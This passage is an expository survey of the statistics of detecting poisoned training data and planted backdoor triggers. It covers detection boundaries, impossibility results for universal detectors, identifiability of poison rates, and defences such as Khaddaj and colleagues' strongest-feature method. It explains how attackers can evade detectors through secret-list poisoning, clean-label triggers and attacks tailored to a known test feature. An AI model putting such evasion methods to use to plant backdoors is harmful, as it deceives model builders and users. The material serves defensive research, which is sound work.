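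The surplus is often largest at a cut-off above the scores where poison is most common. In the earlier example of a million scores, 1,000 of which have a mean of 2, the expected surplus is 3.2 standard deviations at a cut-off of 2, in the middle of the poison. It is 4.4 at a cut-off of 3.5 and 4.0 at a cut-off of 4. This happens because clean items become scarce faster than poisoned ones as the cut-off rises. In the limit of very large datasets, the best cut-off is 2μ if r is below ¼ and √(2 ln N) if r is higher.

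Donoho and Jin proved that higher criticism, like the likelihood-ratio test, succeeds everywhere above the detection boundary. A test based only on the highest score needs r above (1 − √(1 − β))² for every β, which is stricter than the detection boundary when β is below ¾. Fisher's method, a classical way of adding up the evidence from all the p-values, fails throughout the rare and weak range because the noise from the clean items swamps the total.

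Cai and Wu extended the result to many other pairs of distributions. They also describe a version in which the variance of the poisoned scores can differ from 1, and an attack is harder to detect when its scores vary less. With 100 poisoned items in a million, the boundary is a shift of about 2.1 if the variance is 1, and 2.6 if it is ½. If the size of the shift varies from one poisoned item to another, the largest shifts determine the boundary, so making most of the poison subtle doesn't help an attacker who leaves some of it conspicuous. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) gives conditions under which a related test also works when the contamination rate is unknown.

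Near the boundary, detection can require enormous datasets. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected surplus for √N poisoned items with r = 0.05, a shift of about 1.2 when N is a million. This poisoning is detectable in theory, but at a million items the surplus is 1.6 standard deviations, below the maximum of about 2.3 that chance alone typically produces, and it is still below the chance level at ten billion. With r = 0.1, the surplus already exceeds the chance level at a million.

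A single very small p-value can also make HC huge by chance. Donoho and Jin therefore recommend, in their 2015 review, leaving out p-values below 1/N. In their simulations with between 1,000 and 125,000 clean scores, this lowered the threshold for a 1% false positive rate from about 10 to about 4. False positive and false negative rates can also shrink at very different speeds. *Detecting Sparse Mixtures* (2015) reports cases in which tests that don't know γ and μ have a far higher false positive rate than false negative rate, while the reverse is true of the likelihood-ratio test. A relatively high false positive rate is a drawback for a defender who screens many datasets, few of them poisoned.

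Higher criticism still needs an accurate description of clean scores. The 2015 review applies it to measurements of 3,571 genes in two kinds of leukaemia. The p-value for the whole collection was about 0.00005 when Donoho and Jin assumed that unaffected genes follow a bell curve, but about 0.01, or 200 times larger, when they estimated it by randomly shuffling the data. The test also needs a score that poison raises, and a tester who doesn't know Pb can't be sure of having one.

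### Detecting poison without locating it

Identifying the poisoned items takes a much larger shift than detecting that they are there. Suppose a filter removes every item that scores above √(2q ln N), where the defender chooses q. About N^(1 − q) clean items score that high, ignoring slowly varying factors. The filter removes fewer clean items than there are poisoned ones only if q is greater than β, and it catches most of the poison only if the cut-off is below μ, which means q must be less than r. Both conditions can hold only if r is greater than β, while detection requires only that r exceed ρ*(β).

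For a million items, the two limits correspond to these shifts:

| Expected poisoned items | β | Shift needed to detect poison | Shift needed to pick out most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ½ | above 0 | 3.7 |
| 100 | ⅔ | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| 10 | ⅚ | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The formulas describe very large datasets, so these values are rough guides, and the zero in the first row is the least realistic. According to the 2015 review, detection changes gradually from nearly impossible to fairly reliable at finite N, though the change happens over a relatively narrow range when N is reasonably large.

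Between the two limits, a defender may be able to identify a few of the most extreme items. If 100 poisoned items have a shift of 3, a cut-off of 5 flags two or three items on average, nearly all of them poisoned, and leaves about 98 poisoned items in the dataset. Lowering the cut-off to 3 catches half the poisoned items but also removes about 1,350 clean ones.

Donoho and Jin analysed a standard procedure for flagging individual items while limiting the expected share of flags that are false. It stops working at the same boundary as the test based on the highest score, (1 − √(1 − β))². With 1,000 poisoned items in a million, that is a shift of about 1.5. Below it, higher criticism can in principle detect the contamination from the surplus of moderately high scores, but the flagging procedure can't reliably identify any of the poisoned items. The defender can then act only on the collection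 as a whole, for example by discarding it or going back to whoever supplied it.

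## Can one test catch every attack?

The likelihood-ratio test requires the poison distribution Pb, which a real defender seldom knows. Pichler and colleagues asked how well a test can perform without Pb when it must work against every attack.

### Four detectors

Four types of detector test whether a training set came from the clean distribution P0 or from the mixture P1, but each has access to different information.

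| Detector | Information available |
|---|---|
| Type 0 | The trained model and M clean items |
| Type 1 | The training set and M clean items |
| Type 2 | The training set and P0 itself |
| Type 3 | The training set, P0 and Pb |

The task gets easier from Type 0 to Type 3, because a defender with more information can always do what a defender with less can do. A defender with the training set can train the model, one who knows P0 can draw M clean items from it, and one who knows Pb can ignore it. The other three types can therefore guarantee any error rate that a Type 0 detector can.

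By the same argument, if no Type 2 detector can guarantee a given error rate, no Type 0 or Type 1 detector can either, however many clean items the defender collects. Pichler and colleagues therefore prove their main result for Type 2 detectors.

Even a Type 3 detector fails if Pb can be almost identical to P0, so they also count only attacks with TV(P0, Pb) ≥ 1 − β for some fixed β. With β = 0.001, the two distributions hardly overlap. If an item were equally likely to come from either, someone who knew both distributions could identify its source with an error rate of at most 0.05%.

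### The impossibility theorem

Write |X| for the number of different values an item can take, which Pichler and colleagues call the alphabet size. Suppose a Type 2 detector has an average error of at most α against every allowed pair of P0 and Pb. They prove that if |X| is infinite, α must be ½, which is no better than tossing a coin. If |X| is finite, the training set must contain at least

N ≥ (ln 2α)/2 + √((ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1)·ln(1/(2α)))

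items. When β|X| is large, this is roughly √(β|X|·ln(1/(2α))), so the required number of items grows with the square root of the number of possible values.

The proof uses a source that produces a trillion different pictures, all equally likely. The attacker picks a billion of them at random, keeps the list secret, and draws all the poison from it. The list covers a thousandth of the possible pictures, so the distance between P0 and Pb is 0.999.

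A Type 3 detector has the list and can check the dataset against it. A clean set of 10,000 pictures contains about 10 that are on the list. If 1% of the set is poisoned, it contains about 110, and the detector is almost never wrong.

A Type 2 detector doesn't have the list. Since the attacker chose the entries at random, a picture from the list looks like any other picture to someone who hasn't seen it. The only clue is repetition, because draws from a billion pictures repeat sooner than draws from a trillion. As long as no entry on the list has come up twice, the poisoned dataset follows exactly the same distribution as a clean one, and the detector can only guess. For N draws from a list of M entries, the chance of no repeats is at least

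(1 − N/M)^N ≥ e^(−N²/(M − N)).

Averaged over all the lists the attacker might have picked, the detector's error is therefore at least half of this. At least one list must produce an error no lower than the average, so for every detector there is an attack that meets this bound. With 10,000 pictures and a list of a billion, the error is at least 45%, even if the attacker supplied the entire dataset.

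For an infinite alphabet, the attacker can make the list as long as they like, so repeats become arbitrarily rare and the error approaches 50%. The theorem allows a different attack for each detector, so it doesn't imply that a single attack defeats every detector. In the example, anyone who obtained the list could detect the poison.

Pichler and colleagues state the infinite case of the theorem for all β from 0 to 1, but the proof works only when β is above 0. The theorem fails at β = 0 if the possible values are whole numbers, because the attacker can then use only numbers that P0 never produces, and a detector that knows P0 can flag those. For continuous measurements, the theorem does hold at β = 0, by a slightly different argument. Any exact value has probability zero under P0, so a finite secret list of values is at distance 1 from P0, yet each value on the list still looks ordinary.

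### The bound for real datasets

Pichler and colleagues calculated the minimum N for several well-known datasets, with an average error of 10% and β = 0.001.

| Dataset | Possible values | Minimum number of items |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 256^3072 | 10^3697 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256^784 | 10^942 |
| MNIST in pure black and white | 2^784 | 10^116 |
| Adult (census records) | 10^21.86 | 10^9 |
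| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10^13.51 | 10^5 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10^6.35 | 10^1 |

The first figure comes from the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 picture, each of which has 256 levels. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and no conceivable data collection could close the gap. The entry for Iris shows only the power of ten, but the formula gives about 59. Iris contains 150 flowers, so it's the only dataset here that a universal detector might handle.

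Even that is doubtful when little of the data is poisoned. The poison rate γ doesn't appear in the bound because the proof treats a repeat anywhere among the N draws as a clue, but only repeats among the poisoned items matter. Counting these repeats alone makes the required N about 100 times larger at γ = 1%, which raises it into the thousands for Iris.

### When the alphabet is small

Pichler and colleagues also prove a positive result. A Type 2 detector with average error α exists if

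α > 2|X|·exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²).

The detector records how often each value occurs in the training set and measures the total variation distance between these frequencies and P0. It flags the set if the distance is at least γ(1 − β)/2, which is half the smallest distance the poison can cause. With enough data, the distance stays below this threshold for a clean set and above it for a poisoned one.

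This result can require far more items than necessary. Suppose there are 100 possible values, γ is 1%, and the poison never overlaps with clean data, so β = 0. For an average error of 10%, the formula requires N to be above 3.8 × 10⁸. But as with the lightened pixel, a defender who knows P0 can flag any dataset that contains a value P0 never produces. With this test, 300 items are enough to catch 95% of poisoned sets.

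Much of the excess comes from the proof, which bounds the error in each value's frequency separately and then adds up the worst cases. Bounding the total error directly lowers the figure for the same detector to about 1.5 million. In general, the squared alphabet size in the formula is unnecessary. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) gives a test whose sample size grows only in proportion to the number of values.

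The best tests need even fewer samples. Identity testing means deciding whether data come exactly from a known distribution or from one at least ε away, with distance measured as twice the total variation distance. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) summarises earlier research showing that this takes on the order of √n/ε² samples for n possible values. In the example with 100 values, ε is 0.02 and the formula gives 25,000, ignoring a constant factor. The required sample grows with the square root of n, as in the impossibility bound, and for pictures that square root is still enormous.

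### Are the attacks in the proof realistic?

One objection is that natural data don't look like the clean distribution in the proof. If every combination of pixel values were equally likely, nearly all pictures would look like television static. Real photographs are a tiny, highly structured subset of the possible images.

The theorem still applies, because the secret list works with any source that rarely produces the same item twice. An attacker could take a billion genuine photographs of aircraft, label them correctly, and draw the "poison" at random from this private stock. The stock is a tiny part of what the clean source can produce, so the distance between P0 and Pb is close to 1. A detector without access to the stock can again detect the poison only from repeated photographs.

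This attack does no harm, because a model trained on genuine, correctly labelled photographs learns to recognise aircraft. It counts as an attack under the theorem because the definition requires only that Pb be far from P0, whatever the effect on the model. The theorem therefore leaves open whether one test could detect every attack that works, which Esfandiari and colleagues claim to have proved.

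Pichler and colleagues construct one harmful attack, but against a weak detector. Each item has two measurements and a label, +1 or −1. The measurements scatter around (1, 1) for one label and (−1, −1) for the other. The detector multiplies the measurements by the label, combines them into a single number with weights 0.981 and 0.196, and checks whether these numbers follow the expected bell curve. An attacker who knows the weights flips an item's label and moves its measurements so that the combined number keeps exactly the same distribution. With 150 items and γ = 50%, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and missed the attack, although the attack moved the decision boundary of a classifier trained on the data.

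A second combination of the measurements, at right angles to the first, would have exposed this attack, because in that direction the poisoned items lie on average about seven standard deviations from the clean ones. The example shows the danger of relying on one fixed feature that the attacker knows about, but it isn't evidence that a harmful attack exists against every test.

Pichler and colleagues concede that detection can work in specific scenarios, and cite published methods that do. They conclude that a detector has to rely on assumptions about the data or the attack, and they call the design of universal detectors "an exercise in futility". That conclusion is fair under their broad definition of an attack, but their proof does not establish it for attacks that have to change a model's behaviour.

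### Out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection is a related problem with a larger theoretical literature. The algorithm is trained only on ordinary items and must later recognise items from another source, such as a picture of a cat sent to an aircraft classifier. It has no examples of these items to learn from, just as a Type 1 detector has no examples of the poison.

In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call this problem learnable if an algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest possible for each pair of ordinary and strange distributions as the number of ordinary training items grows. A single rate must hold for every pair under consideration.

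Pichler and colleagues apply a version of this definition to whole datasets. Each "item" is a set of N training examples, where clean sets are ordinary and poisoned sets are strange. They prove that the problem is learnable exactly when a Type 1 detector with enough clean data can get as close as desired to the error of the best Type 3 detector. In that case, not knowing the attack adds almost no error. The proof is short because the best rule for a known pair is the likelihood-ratio test, so the theorem is largely a translation between two fields. Researchers can use it to identify which existing results to look at.

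Many of those results are negative. Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn the task for all pairs of distributions if ordinary and strange items may overlap. If the items never overlap, an algorithm that uses standard fully connected neural networks can learn the task only when the number of possible inputs is finite. They conclude that "we should not expect a universally working" algorithm. These theorems concern single items. Pichler and colleagues prove a similar impossibility result for a detector that has the training set and P0 and must decide whether one further item is clean or poisoned.

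Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more optimistic. They relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can depend on the distributions. Even under this weaker standard, a lack of overlap between ordinary and strange items doesn't guarantee that detection can be learned, because infinitely many explanations fit any finite sample. Learning is possible if a known minimum distance τ separates ordinary from strange items. The algorithm then accepts everything within τ of an ordinary item it has seen and rejects the rest. Learning is also possible if one of the two distributions has a density that changes smoothly.

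Smoothness rules out the secret list, which puts all its probability on isolated points. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data have properties like smoothness. The amount of data can still be a problem, because the number of examples needed to cover the region of ordinary items to within τ can grow exponentially with the number of measurements, and a picture has thousands of measurements.

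### Innocent differences

Identity tests also assume that a clean dataset follows P0 exactly. But the defender's description of clean data is always slightly wrong, perhaps because a camera has changed or the photographs come from a different season. With enough data, an identity test will flag these differences even when nobody has poisoned the dataset.

A tolerant test accepts any distribution within ε₁ of P0 and must still flag any distribution at least ε₂ away. Canonne, Jain and colleagues worked out the cost. Ignoring constant factors, a sample of size

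√n/ε₂² + n·max{ε₁/ε₂², (ε₁/ε₂²)²}

is enough, and they prove that no test can reduce the second term by more than a factor of about ln n.

With a million possible values and 1% poison that hardly overlaps with clean data, ε₂ is about 0.02, and the formula gives 2.5 million items if the test tolerates no innocent differences. Tolerating differences about 3% as large as the poison's effect requires almost no extra data. Tolerating differences half as large as the effect requires between 45 million and 630 million items. If innocent differences can be as large as the poison's effect, no amount of data is enough for a test that uses only the distance from P0.

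*Testing Imprecise Hypotheses* (Kania, Manole and colleagues, 2025) proves that the chi-squared statistic, a standard way to compare observed frequencies with expected ones, is not the best choice for a tolerant test. It also confirms that a test with wider tolerance misses more real deviations.

A defender who knows P0 only through a sample of clean items uses a Type 2 detector rather than a Type 1, and this requires relatively few extra items. With no tolerance and ε₂ = 0.02, the formulas of Canonne, Jain and colleagues give the same order of sample size for both types when there are a million possible values, and about twice as many items for Type 2 when there are a billion.

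A defender with no trustworthy information about the clean source is in a much worse position. *Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (Shinohara, Sandberg and Johansson, 2026) studies an operator who designs a controller from an unknown machine's recorded sensor readings, some of which an attacker can alter. Suppose machines A and B produce the same readings, except that B's second sensor adds half of the first sensor's reading. If an attacker subtracts that half from B's records, they become identical to A's honest records.

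Any detector must give the same answer for identical data, so one that accepts the honest records also accepts the forged records identical to them. Limiting how many sensors the attacker can reach doesn't help. An operator who knew how the sensors were related could find inconsistencies, and Shinohara and colleagues mention that a long stretch of untouched data might also make detection possible.

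### Partial knowledge of the attack

A defender who knows something about the attack falls between a Type 2 detector, which has no information about Pb, and a Type 3 detector, which has full information. One option is to limit the attacker's choices. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarises a model by Christiano and colleagues in which the attacker chooses the data distribution but the trigger is drawn from it at random. In this setting, a defender with unlimited computing power has a general defence exactly when the class of rules the trained model might learn is itself learnable from examples.

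A defender could also learn to recognise the trigger from examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who install a trigger rule only through the labels of poisoned items. Such an attack works only if the training program produces a model that separates inputs with the trigger from inputs without it. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same program and get a model that recognises the trigger too. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too complex for the defender to learn in this way.

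Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together as the number of examples grew. Both stayed at chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. The result concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, not deciding whether a dataset contains one. A defender who already has labelled examples of the trigger usually knows there has been an attack.

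## What must be assumed before planted data can be identified?

Suppose a long record of coin tosses shows 60% heads. The coin may be bent and the record honest. Or the coin may be fair, and someone may have picked 20% of the tosses at random and replaced them with heads, because

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6.

More tosses give a more precise estimate of the 60%, but no number of tosses can show which explanation is correct, because both predict 60%.

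### A mixture does not reveal its parts

A universal detector fails on pictures because it would need far too much data. In the coin example, no amount of data would help, because the data doesn't contain the answer.

In the mixture model, a defender with unlimited data learns P1 and wants to split it into (1 − γ)P0 + γPb. If the defender knows nothing else, a split with no poison (γ = 0 and P0 = P1) always fits, and so do many others. For example, 60% heads could come from a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, or from one that lands heads two times in three and has 10% of its tosses replaced by tails. The poison rate γ is therefore not identifiable, meaning that even the exact distribution of the data does not determine it.

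### What a known clean distribution adds

Now suppose the defender knows that the coin was fair, so P0 is known. Write p0(x), p1(x) and pb(x) for the probabilities that the three distributions give to an item x. Rearranging the mixture formula gives

γ·pb(x) = p1(x) − (1 − γ)·p0(x).

The left side can't be negative, so 1 − γ can't exceed p1(x)/p0(x) for any item the clean source can produce. The item with the lowest ratio sets the limit:

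γ ≥ γ* = 1 − inf p1(x)/p0(x),

where inf means the minimum, or the value the ratio approaches if it never reaches a minimum. The rate γ* is itself possible, because putting it into the first formula gives a valid distribution for the poison.

For the coin, the ratio is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for heads and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for tails. The smallest possible poison rate is therefore 20%, which requires every poisoned toss to be heads. Higher rates could also produce 60% heads. The attacker could have supplied 40% of the tosses with a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, or all of them with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time.

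Replacing p1 by the mixture in the formula for γ* shows when the smallest rate is the true one:

γ* = γ·(1 − inf pb(x)/p0(x)).

The two rates are equal only if the last ratio falls to zero somewhere, meaning that the attacker's source never produces some of the clean items, or produces them vanishingly rarely compared with the clean source. Otherwise, part of the poison is indistinguishable from clean data. For the attacker's 75% coin, the lowest ratio is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so half the poison looks like fair tosses and γ* is 20% instead of 40%.

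Blanchard, Lee and Scott proved in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (2010) that every P1 different from P0 can be split into P0 and poison in exactly one way such that the poison contains no share of P0, and that this split has the smallest poison rate. This condition on the poison later became known as irreducibility.

The magenta-square attack satisfies this assumption because every poisoned picture has a patch. With γ = 1%, unpatched photographs are 0.99 times as common in the training data as in clean data, so γ* equals the true rate of 1%. If the attacker added an equal number of ordinary photographs to the poison, the true rate would be 2%, but γ* would still be 1%. This underestimate would do no harm because the added photographs are harmless.

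Irreducibility can fail in less obvious ways. *Rethinking Class-Prior Estimation for Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that it fails in many applications because any item could belong to either class. When clean and poison scores both follow bell curves, irreducibility depends on their spread. If clean scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, poison with the same spread and any other mean is irreducible. If the poison instead has mean 2 and standard deviation 2, irreducibility fails and γ* is about 74% of the true rate. Moving the poison's mean to 5 raises this to 99%.

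The limit γ* also depends on the mixture model. If the attacker chooses items by their content, as with the 100 altered fighter jets, γ* can be higher than the share of items altered.

### Estimating the smallest rate from samples

A defender doesn't need the full distributions to get a lower bound on γ. Take any rule that flags some items, and let a be the share of clean items it flags and b the share of suspect items. Even if the rule flags every poisoned item, b is at most (1 − γ)a + γ, so

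γ ≥ (b − a)/(1 − a).

A rule that flags magenta patches has a = 0.5% and b ≈ 1.5%, and the bound again gives 1%.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott allow for sampling error in both shares. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sample share can differ from the true one, gives a margin of 0.14 percentage points for a million items at 95% confidence. With a million items in both the reference set and the suspect set, the lower bound on γ is about 0.7%, with at least 90% confidence. Any bound above zero is evidence of contamination, so the same calculation is also a dataset-level test. With only 10,000 items in each set, the margin is 1.4 points and the bound is useless, although a sharper calculation based on exact counts would still detect the surplus.

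If the defender tries richer and richer families of rules as the data grow, the lower bound converges to γ*. However, Blanchard, Lee and Scott prove that, unless items have a limited number of possible values, no method can put a reliable upper bound below 100% on the poison rate for every attack. For example, the attacker with a secret stock of genuine photographs can supply the whole dataset without being noticed, so any reliable upper bound must be 100%. The poison rate is identifiable in this case because the stock leaves out most possible pictures, but a defender would need an impossible amount of data to find it.

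### When the reference set is contaminated too

A defender may not have any clean data. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2013) studies two samples that each contain some items from the other's source. In its example from nuclear physics, it is very difficult to collect neutron pulses without gamma rays among them. The paper proves that the two sources and both contamination rates are identifiable if the rates add up to less than 1 and neither source's distribution is a mixture that includes the other.

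This second condition is a strong assumption, as an example with coin flips shows. Suppose 50% of the flips in the reference record are heads, and 60% in the suspect record. The only pair of sources that meets the condition is a coin that always lands tails and one that always lands heads, which would mean that half of the reference record is contaminated. If the clean coin was actually fair, that estimate is wrong, and nothing in either record would reveal the mistake.

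The method always chooses the two sources that are farthest apart. Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues defend this choice by proving that no other rule meets four reasonable requirements. Two of these are that the rule works for every pair of different distributions and that its estimated rates never jump when the true rates change slightly. A defender who knows more about the sources, for instance that both are bell curves, doesn't need a rule that works for every pair and may get a different answer.

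### Triggers and natural features

Nobody can write down P0 for photographs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that triggers are therefore "fundamentally indistinguishable from features already present in the dataset" unless one makes strong assumptions about the data. A feature is any property that a picture either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a magenta square.

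Researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on these pictures is more likely to predict "cat" when someone adds a hat to a picture of something else. Yet a cat in a hat is a plausible photograph, and "cat" is the correct label for it. Sometimes an attacker doesn't need to change the training data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", and earlier researchers found that antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10, which has a class for deer.

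Khaddaj and colleagues offer examples rather than a theorem, but their claim can be stated exactly. If an attacker and an honest photographer who likes cats in hats could both produce the same dataset, a detector must give the same result in both cases, as with the forged sensor records.

This applies only to attacks that match something an honest source could produce. The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, and Khaddaj and colleagues suggest that more careful editing would make them blend in better. A defender who knew how rarely cats wear hats could also notice too many hats in the data, but that defender would already know something about P0.

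### What earlier defences assume

If the claim is right, every defence that works must rely on an assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four such assumptions, often unstated, in earlier work.

Many defences assume that poisoned and clean items form separate groups in a neural network's internal features, and look for outliers among those features. An attacker who knows this can design poisoned items that don't form a separate group. Other defences assume that the trigger has a particular form, such as a small size. That assumption fails when the trigger is a larger object, such as a hat.

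Charles Jin, Melinda Sun and Martin Rinard assume that training on poisoned items does not improve a model's accuracy on clean ones. Their method, inverse self-paced learning, works against many attacks, but a well-made clean-label attack can violate the assumption because its pictures still match their labels.

The fourth assumption is that useful features appear in more of the clean data than the attacker can alter. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi combine many models so that changing a fixed number of training items provably can't change the combined answer, but their method is accurate only if this assumption holds. Many useful features are rare, so in practice the guarantee covers only a small number of poisoned items.

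### Assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger affects the model more strongly than any other feature that appears in the same number of items. They measure this effect using the margin, which is the model's score for an item's given label minus its highest score for any other label. For a poisoned jet labelled "airliner", a large margin means the model has learned the false label.

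Let g(j) be the average margin on items that have a feature, for models trained on random parts of the dataset that contain exactly j such items but not the item being scored. The strength of the feature at j is the gain from one more example:

s(j) = g(j + 1) − g(j).

A feature is strong if one more example of it helps the model a lot, as with a rare breed of dog, and weak if it helps little, as with grass. Khaddaj and colleagues put a red square on a random 1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, gave them all the same label, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. The margin on poisoned pictures rose steadily with the number of other poisoned pictures in the training half, while the margin on clean pictures hardly changed.

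Suppose k items contain the trigger and each model trains on a fraction a of the data. The assumption is that, for some δ > 0,

s_trigger(ak) ≥ s_other(ak) + δ

for every other feature that appears in k items. Khaddaj and colleagues justify it by the attack's success. A model trained without the poison has a low margin on items with the trigger, and a model trained with all of it has a high one, so the strength must be large at some point in between. This is a good reason to expect a strong trigger, but it doesn't show that the strength is large at ak, or that no natural feature is stronger. They reply that a stronger natural feature would itself make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one instead. A defender who wants to remove the planted trigger would still have missed it.

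### Finding the strongest feature

A defender can't measure every possible feature separately, so Khaddaj and colleagues use datamodels, which approximate the margin on an item by adding up one weight for each training item present. They estimate the weights by training many models on random subsets of the data and recording the results. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight that items with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that other items have on them.

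The search for poison thus becomes a search for the k items that support one another most. Khaddaj and colleagues prove that the poisoned items are the unique best solution if

δ > 2kC√ε·N^(1/4),

where ε is the datamodels' mean squared error and C is a constant.

This condition is much harder to meet than it looks, because the theorem counts any set of k items as a feature, including the poisoned set with one item swapped for a clean one. If all poisoned items help one another equally and clean items have no effect, that swap lowers the strength by a fraction of only about 2/k. With 750 poisoned items out of 50,000 and C = 1, the datamodels' typical error would have to be more than eight million times smaller than the trigger's strength. Khaddaj and colleagues note that the theorem could be limited to a class of valid features, which could exclude such near copies. Their algorithm applies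 no such limit, so the theorem explains the idea behind the method better than it explains the results.

The exact search is also impractical. It requires knowing k, and even a simplified version took commercial software several days. The algorithm instead tries ten values of k between 10 and 5,120. For each value, it starts from 1,000 random sets and repeatedly makes the best swap in each set until no swap improves it. Items that often end up in the final sets get high scores, and the defender removes the 10% with the highest scores.

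Khaddaj and colleagues tested this on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They trained 100,000 models for each, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors. For one attack, they removed the top 20%. The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's label.

| Attack | Poison rate | No defence | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest-feature method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels, first trigger | 1.5% | 87.9% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
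| False labels, first trigger | 5% | 96.4% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| False labels, second trigger | 1.5% | 50.5% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| False labels, second trigger | 5% | 99.2% | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| Clean-label, pictures also distorted | 1.5% | 15.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Clean-label, pictures also distorted | 5% | 58.6% | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 5% | 26.1% | 9.9% | 3.6% |
| Clean-label, trigger only | 10% | 50.6% | 26.1% | 3.4% |

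The method reduced every attack to below 4%. Inverse self-paced learning did slightly better on the first six attacks and clearly worse on the last two, where the poison is ordinary, correctly labelled pictures with a trigger added.

The method lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. When 750 items are poisoned and the defender removes 5,000, at least 4,250 of those removed are clean. The method would also remove 5,000 items from a dataset with no poison. It filters individual items for someone who already suspects an attack, and it doesn't test whether there was one.

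### Where the assumption fails

One of the eight attacks violated the assumption at first. To check this, Khaddaj and colleagues ranked the items in each attack by how strongly the known poisoned items affected them. They scored each ranking by its AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned item ranks above a random clean one, which is 50% for guessing. The AUROC was at least 97% for seven attacks but only 60.9% for the false-label attack with the first trigger at 5%.

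Half of the dataset contained about 1,250 poisoned pictures, enough for a model trained on that half to learn the trigger fully. Adding one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUROC to 99.3%. Khaddaj and colleagues could make this correction because they knew which pictures were poisoned. A real defender would have to try several fractions without knowing which one worked.

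A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, which may be valuable. For example, a filter that removes the items with the most influence on one another could delete the photographs from which the model learns to recognise a rare breed of dog.

Results may also depend on what "strong" means. *BAN* (2024) tries to separate backdoor features from ordinary ones inside a trained network, and reports that the features of simple patch triggers are less prominent and harder to separate than those of more advanced attacks. This doesn't contradict the results on CIFAR-10, because it concerns prominence within one model rather than the effect of adding a training item. But a defender can't assume that a crude trigger will stand out on every measure.

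### Backdoors that nobody planted

There are other cases like the tennis ball. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 models downloaded from the internet, which they took to have been trained normally on clean data. They count a model as vulnerable if it is accurate on ordinary inputs but some fixed change to those inputs makes it give a chosen wrong answer on most of them, even though a person would still recognise the originals. They deliberately apply this definition whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

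For each type of known backdoor attack, a search program starts from a few clean inputs and adjusts a trigger until the model gives the wrong answer, with a penalty for large changes. A trigger counts only if it is no larger than the ones attackers plant. The search found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. Three existing scanners, built to find planted backdoors, found 24, 53 and 65.

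In one ImageNet model, adding a patch that covered 0.9% of the image made the model assign the chosen label to 93.8% of the 50,000 test images. A planted patch that Tao and colleagues used for comparison covered 4.6%. In a model that classifies film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test reviews.

Across 20 CIFAR-10 models, natural patches had an average success rate of 88%, counting only the best result for each model. Triggers that warp the picture slightly reached 32%, and Tao and colleagues conclude that they have no natural counterpart. Triggers that replace half of the picture with another image reached almost 100%, but these are weak evidence of a hidden flaw because a person might also hesitate to label such a picture.

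The training data seem to be an important cause. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models, then tested them on models with different designs. Most still succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Tao and colleagues suspect that the models learn the same accidental patterns from the dataset.

Natural backdoors are a problem for model-level tests that treat finding a trigger as proof of poisoning. Tao and colleagues cite earlier work in which scanners wrongly flagged many clean models for this reason. A better search makes the problem worse because it finds more natural triggers.

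### Anomaly and intent

Given enough items, a defender can determine whether a dataset is anomalous, meaning that it departs from a stated clean distribution or a reference set. Determining whether someone meant harm requires more than the data.

Suppose a new batch of aircraft photographs contains an unusual number of airliners with magenta tails. The batch may come from an airport where one airline paints its tails that colour. Or an attacker may have chosen genuine photographs of the same aircraft so that the model would learn to connect magenta with "airliner". Bayes' rule describes what the photographs can contribute:

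odds of an attack after seeing the data = odds before × (probability of the data given an attack)/(probability of the data given an honest source).

If a poisoner and an honest collector would produce the same photographs with the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1. A defender who thought that 1 dataset in 100 was poisoned should still think so after examining the batch, however large it is. Exact copies of one magenta square on jets labelled "airliner" would greatly raise the odds of poisoning, but only because the defender already believes that honest collectors rarely make that mistake. To tell the two explanations for the magenta tails apart, the defender needs other evidence, such as who supplied the photographs and why.

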